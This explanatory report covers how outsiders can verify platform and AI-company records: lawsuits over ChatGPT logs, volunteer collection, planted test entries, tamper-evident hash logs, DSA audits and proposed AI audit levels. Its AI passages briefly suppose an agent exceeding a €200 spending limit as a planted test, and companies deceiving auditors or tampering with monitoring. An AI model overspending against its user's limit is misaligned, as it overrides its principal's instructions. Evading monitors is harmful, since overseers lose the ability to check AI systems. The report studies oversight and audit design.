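In the US, lawyers have obtained access to private chat logs that researchers have not been given. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted its logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. Some users also objected, and at least one asked to join the case to defend their privacy, but the judge refused.

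The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and then accepted a sample of 20 million, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Syzov, 2026). OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that almost none of it was relevant to the case. The court ordered OpenAI to hand it over anyway. It considered users sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs and how they could use them.

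Those safeguards led to another dispute. Syzov reports that OpenAI supplied the sample in December 2025 with so much blacked out that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, and asked the judge to punish it (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit began. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the need to protect its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The main copyright question was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

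If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, OpenAI can prepare chat data on a large scale when it wants to, and it would be harder for the company to cite the work involved as a reason to refuse researchers. The privacy objection would remain, since what people write can often identify them even after software has removed their names.

Lawsuits are a poor source of research data. Conversation logs go to both sides' lawyers and experts, who may use them only for the case, and the users have no say. Vetted researchers in the EU, by contrast, must publish what they find.

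## How can an outsider tell whether a record is complete and accurate?

Facebook left half of its US users out of a dataset, and Fabio Giglietto noticed because he could compare the dataset with other figures the company had published. Most records have no second set of figures, so outsiders need other ways to find faults. A record can have four kinds of fault, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

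| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An event never enters the record | A platform shows an ad but doesn't add it to its library | Collect events independently and look for them in the record |
| An entry is wrong | X dated every moderation decision to the day the content appeared | Create an event with known details, or compare the entry with someone else's records |
| The company later changes or removes an entry | X's library returned over 260 Hero Wars ads in May 2024 and none in June | Keep the record in a log that reveals any change to old entries |
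| An entry exists but nobody can find it | A library accepts only an advertiser's exact name | Search in several ways for entries known to exist |

One failed search rarely shows what went wrong. The empty Hero Wars report would have looked the same if X had deleted the ads or if its search tool had broken. In spring 2026 the Austrian research institute ÖIAT searched the libraries of Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok for ads that had appeared in people's feeds. According to ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories*, testers could find hardly any Snapchat ads until March. That result alone does not show whether Snapchat had failed to record the ads or failed to display them.

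### Collecting events independently

The most direct way to find omissions is to build a second record. Volunteers can install a browser extension that saves every ad they see, and researchers can then look for those ads in the company's library. Suppose the volunteers capture 500 ads and the researchers find 430 of them. The library's coverage is then:

430 ÷ 500 = 86%

Another 500 ads would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 83% to 89%.

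Researchers can also use the result to estimate how many ads ran in total. If the library holds 860,000 ads and that is 86% of the total, the platform ran about 1 million ads and about 140,000 are missing from the library.

The interval accounts only for chance, so it can be badly wrong if the ads the volunteers see aren't typical of the platform. Suppose a library holds 90% of large companies' ads and 50% of small advertisers' ads. If 90% of the ads the volunteers capture come from large companies, the measured coverage is 86%. But if half of all ads come from small advertisers, the true coverage is 70%, far outside the interval. Researchers can reduce this error by recruiting a wider range of volunteers and publishing separate figures for each type of advertiser.

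The width of the interval also depends on how many volunteers supply the ads. If ten people supply all 500, many of the ads will resemble one another, and the sample may be only as informative as 125 independent ads. The interval would then run from about 80% to 92%.

Independent collection works much less well for private AI use than for ads. A few hundred volunteers can catch a fair share of a platform's ads because many people see each ad. With AI, volunteers can supply only their own chats, and they may leave out the embarrassing ones. Researchers would also struggle to match a donated chat to its entry, because a company that protected its users' privacy would have removed the details that identify the chat.

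AI agents are easier to check when they act on other people's systems. A shop that received 500 orders from one company's agents could look for those orders in that company's record, and no user would have to donate data. But the shop would have to know which customers were agents, and it would learn nothing about agents that only read and write files on their user's computer.

### Planting test entries

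An auditor can also create a test event and check whether it is recorded correctly. For an ad library, the auditor buys a harmless ad and notes the payer, dates and targeting criteria. The next day, the auditor searches for the ad by name and by keyword, and checks each field against the notes. Repeating the search after six months, and again after closing the advertiser's account, would show whether the entry is still there.

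Ads that an auditor plants are better for checking accuracy than ads that volunteers capture, because a volunteer who sees an ad doesn't know who paid for it or whom the advertiser wanted to reach. The auditor also doesn't need to plant many. If a library were missing 5% of such ads, an auditor who planted 60 would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 60 in the library (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

However, the result applies only to ads like the planted ones. Auditors can't easily imitate a fraudster with hundreds of stolen accounts, and it would be wrong to run a real scam to see whether the platform recorded it. A company that recognised the auditors' payment card could also take special care to record their ads. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and change them often.

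With AI systems, an auditor could tell an agent to spend no more than €200, offer it a printer whose delivery charge takes the total over the limit, and check whether the company's record shows the overspending. This works if the record is supposed to include every purchase. If the company keeps only a random 0.1% of tasks, a missing entry doesn't show that the company hid anything, because about 999 of every 1,000 test tasks should be missing. The auditor would need to run about 3,000 test tasks to have a 95% chance of finding even one in the record.

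The company could solve this by giving the user a receipt with a code for each task. An auditor could then ask for a particular task's full log before the company deleted it, whether or not the task was in the sample. An auditor could similarly test misuse enforcement by staging violations from ordinary accounts, but this would break the company's rules and could get the auditor banned.

### Logs that reveal changes

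Volunteers and auditors can detect a deleted entry only if they have a copy, but a tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to entries they have never seen. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no easy way of knowing the certificates existed. With Certificate Transparency, a site's owner can search public logs for certificates it never requested.

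The logs depend on hashes, short codes calculated from pieces of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different code. Nobody has a practical way to find two documents with the same hash under the methods these logs use. A log of eight entries, A to H, would work like this:

1. The operator calculates a hash for each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D, and so on) and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes.
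3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, and publishes it.
4. Someone who wants to check entry C asks for three hashes: D's, the one for the pair A–B, and the one for the group E–H.
5. That person hashes C, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. If they match, C is in the log and nobody has altered it.

Each time the log doubles, the check needs only one more hash. A log of 1,024 entries needs 10, and a log of 1,048,576 needs 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, so anyone with a phone could check one entry among a million without downloading the rest.

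The log is append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without anyone noticing. When the operator publishes a new root, outsiders can ask for a short proof that the new log contains everything in the old one, in the same order. The operator can't produce this proof if it has changed or deleted an old entry. It can still correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the original. This would suit registers of AI systems, where an update can otherwise erase the description an auditor needs.

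Outsiders have to save the roots they receive and compare them with those other outsiders received. Otherwise a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to regulators and the other to researchers.

An operator can keep a permanent log and still delete personal data when privacy law requires it, by putting only hashes in the log and storing the text elsewhere. If it deletes the text, the hash remains as evidence that an entry once existed. The operator should add random characters to each text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess by hashing it.

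#### Why the log can still be incomplete

The operator calculates the root hash from whatever it enters in the log, so a platform that left out 140,000 ads would still have a consistent log of the other 860,000. Hashes also don't show whether an entry was true when it was made. If X had put its moderation decisions in such a log, the log would have preserved X's wrong dates.

Certificate Transparency uses signed promises to deal with omissions. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a promise to add it by a deadline. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that don't come with such promises, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. If the operator fails to add a certificate by the deadline, the signed promise serves as proof against it.

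AI companies could adopt part of this arrangement. If an agent's deployer signed a receipt for each purchase, a shop could refuse orders without one, and the shop or the user could later check that the purchase was in the log. But nobody outside the company can refuse an unlogged conversation between a chatbot and its user.

Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logs only in the most demanding of their four levels of audit, a level they consider infeasible today. These logs would cover a company's whole computing infrastructure and be backed by hardware checks. Publishing a daily root hash for an ad library or a list of incidents would be far easier, and there seems little reason to wait until the broader system is feasible.

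### The legal risk of checking

Companies can stop independent collectors by suing them or closing their accounts. New York University's Ad Observatory used its Ad Observer extension partly to find political ads missing from Facebook's library. Facebook ordered the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts the following August. That also cut off their access to Facebook's own ad data and to CrowdTangle, so they could no longer see either of the records they had been comparing.

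In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hateful posts X left online. X accused the group of scraping posts and of using data from a commercial service without permission, and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. The ruling relied partly on a Californian law against such suits, so it gives little protection to researchers elsewhere, and even a successful defence can cost more than a small group can afford.

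Price can also be an obstacle. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) estimate that Reddit's API would cost a typical research project about $12,000 a year. They compared Reddit, X, TikTok and Meta and found that all four gave commercial partners extensive access while restricting researchers. They also argue that companies restrict access as they rely more on AI, since each of the restrictions studied came within six months of a new AI feature. This timing is weak evidence, and less convincing than the difference between commercial and research access, because these companies launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one.

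AI companies have even more control over their critics than social media companies do. People can study many social media posts without logging in, but most leading chatbots have required an account, and their answers are not public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts, which were hard to open because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

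Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would let them appeal through a transparent process if it did. In return, researchers would avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

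The main dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had limited safe harbours for security research, but researchers could not rely on these protections because the companies made that decision themselves. Companies may reasonably fear that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection depends on a later judgement of what a person did, so someone who used a model for fraud would not be covered.

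That answer works less well for suspensions, since a company often has to act before it knows what somebody intends. For those, they suggest letting universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through the researchers' accounts. This would help established academics more than an artist working alone, who would depend on the appeals process.

A safe harbour of this kind would make planted tests much safer for researchers, but it would not protect them from criminal charges or from a shop that objected to a test on its website. A company could also withdraw a voluntary promise as easily as Meta closed CrowdTangle. Companies may respond to pressure, since OpenAI widened its protection to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But a law would better protect a researcher planning a study that might embarrass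 a company.

### What paid auditors add

An auditor with access to a company's systems can avoid relying on unrepresentative volunteers. For an ad library, the auditor could draw 500 ads at random from the platform's billing records and look for each one in the library. Platforms have a strong reason to keep billing records complete, because they don't get paid for ads they fail to bill.

The DSA requires very large services to pay for a yearly audit. Zornetta (2026) calls this one of the law's most significant innovations because nobody could previously verify what platforms disclosed, but the results so far are less encouraging.

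#### The DSA audits

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 DSA audits, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. They often described their evidence and methods too vaguely for others to assess. Solarova (2026) similarly criticizes how auditors checked YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok against rules on recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors, and traces the problem to traditional compliance auditing.

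An audited company can influence the standard it is judged against. In the 2025 audit report for Google Play, Google lists "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks" among its responsibilities. If a company decided that "searchable" meant searchable by advertiser name, an auditor who used that benchmark would pass an ad library that is useless for finding unknown advertisers.

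Auditors also tend to withhold judgement where an independent opinion would be most useful. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises its members to give no conclusion, in many cases, on a duty that the European Commission is already investigating. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

FTI Consulting ignored that advice when it audited X. It was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative conclusions on systemic risks, though even it passed X's defective ad library. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the industry's advice and gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. X may have had other reasons for switching, but other auditors will have noticed that the most critical firm lost its client. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which auditors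 cater to the companies that pay them.

Headline results can be misleading. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 23 services in the second round, published in late 2025, received negative opinions. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, puts the share of negative opinions at 6%, down from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ because KPMG counts the opinion on each duty separately, whereas one failed duty makes a service's overall opinion negative.

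Snapchat was one of only two services in that round to receive a positive overall opinion, though its opinion came with comments. Yet ÖIAT's testers could find hardly any of its ads until the following March. The library may have broken after the audit, in which case the auditor was not at fault, but a yearly audit is a poor way to monitor something that can stop working overnight. The second audit report published by X (2025) covers the period to 30 June, so its conclusions were already five months old when it came out in late November.

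Companies are now publishing the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one case in which the auditor clearly disagreed with its client. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its users, and its auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Paid auditors can therefore publicly criticize their clients, though they can't make them change.

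The new reports also contain figures that an auditor could test by sampling. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether it had missed any. An auditor could review a random sample of unlabelled videos to estimate how many TikTok had missed, at least among those that reviewers can recognise as AI-generated.

#### Proposals for auditing AI companies

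Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit for the leading AI developers. The table gives their estimates of what each would cost and reveal.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
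| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception and selective disclosure | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the first level, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, so they could not confirm that a log of agents' actions was complete. At the second, they could compare a sample of entries with the underlying evidence, but a company might still deceive them by leaving a whole system out of the log.

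The same paper warns that auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. This seems a serious danger for records of misbehaviour, because most of OpenAI's published incidents happened in training and testing, and an audit of ChatGPT alone would miss them.

One proposed safeguard against omissions is to compare a company's logs with the computing time its data centres used. If the logged tasks accounted for 92% of that time, an auditor would ask what the other 8% was for. This resembles checking an ad library against billing records, because running an AI model uses computing power whether or not anyone logs the task. The comparison is technically difficult, however, and would not reveal a small number of harmful tasks among billions.

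Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. Without that rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.

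*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for the controls. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

The accord could still improve on current practice. An auditor who reports to independent board members has some protection from the managers whose work they review, and may find faults in the company's logs that no outsider could. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The companies choose their auditors and write their own internal standards, and the accord has no regulator like the Commission behind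 it.

Neither the accord's four layers of control nor the new deadlines include publishing what the auditors find. Unless the companies choose to publish the findings, the public will know that each company has hired an auditor but not which records the auditor examined, how many entries were missing, or whether the company fixed them.
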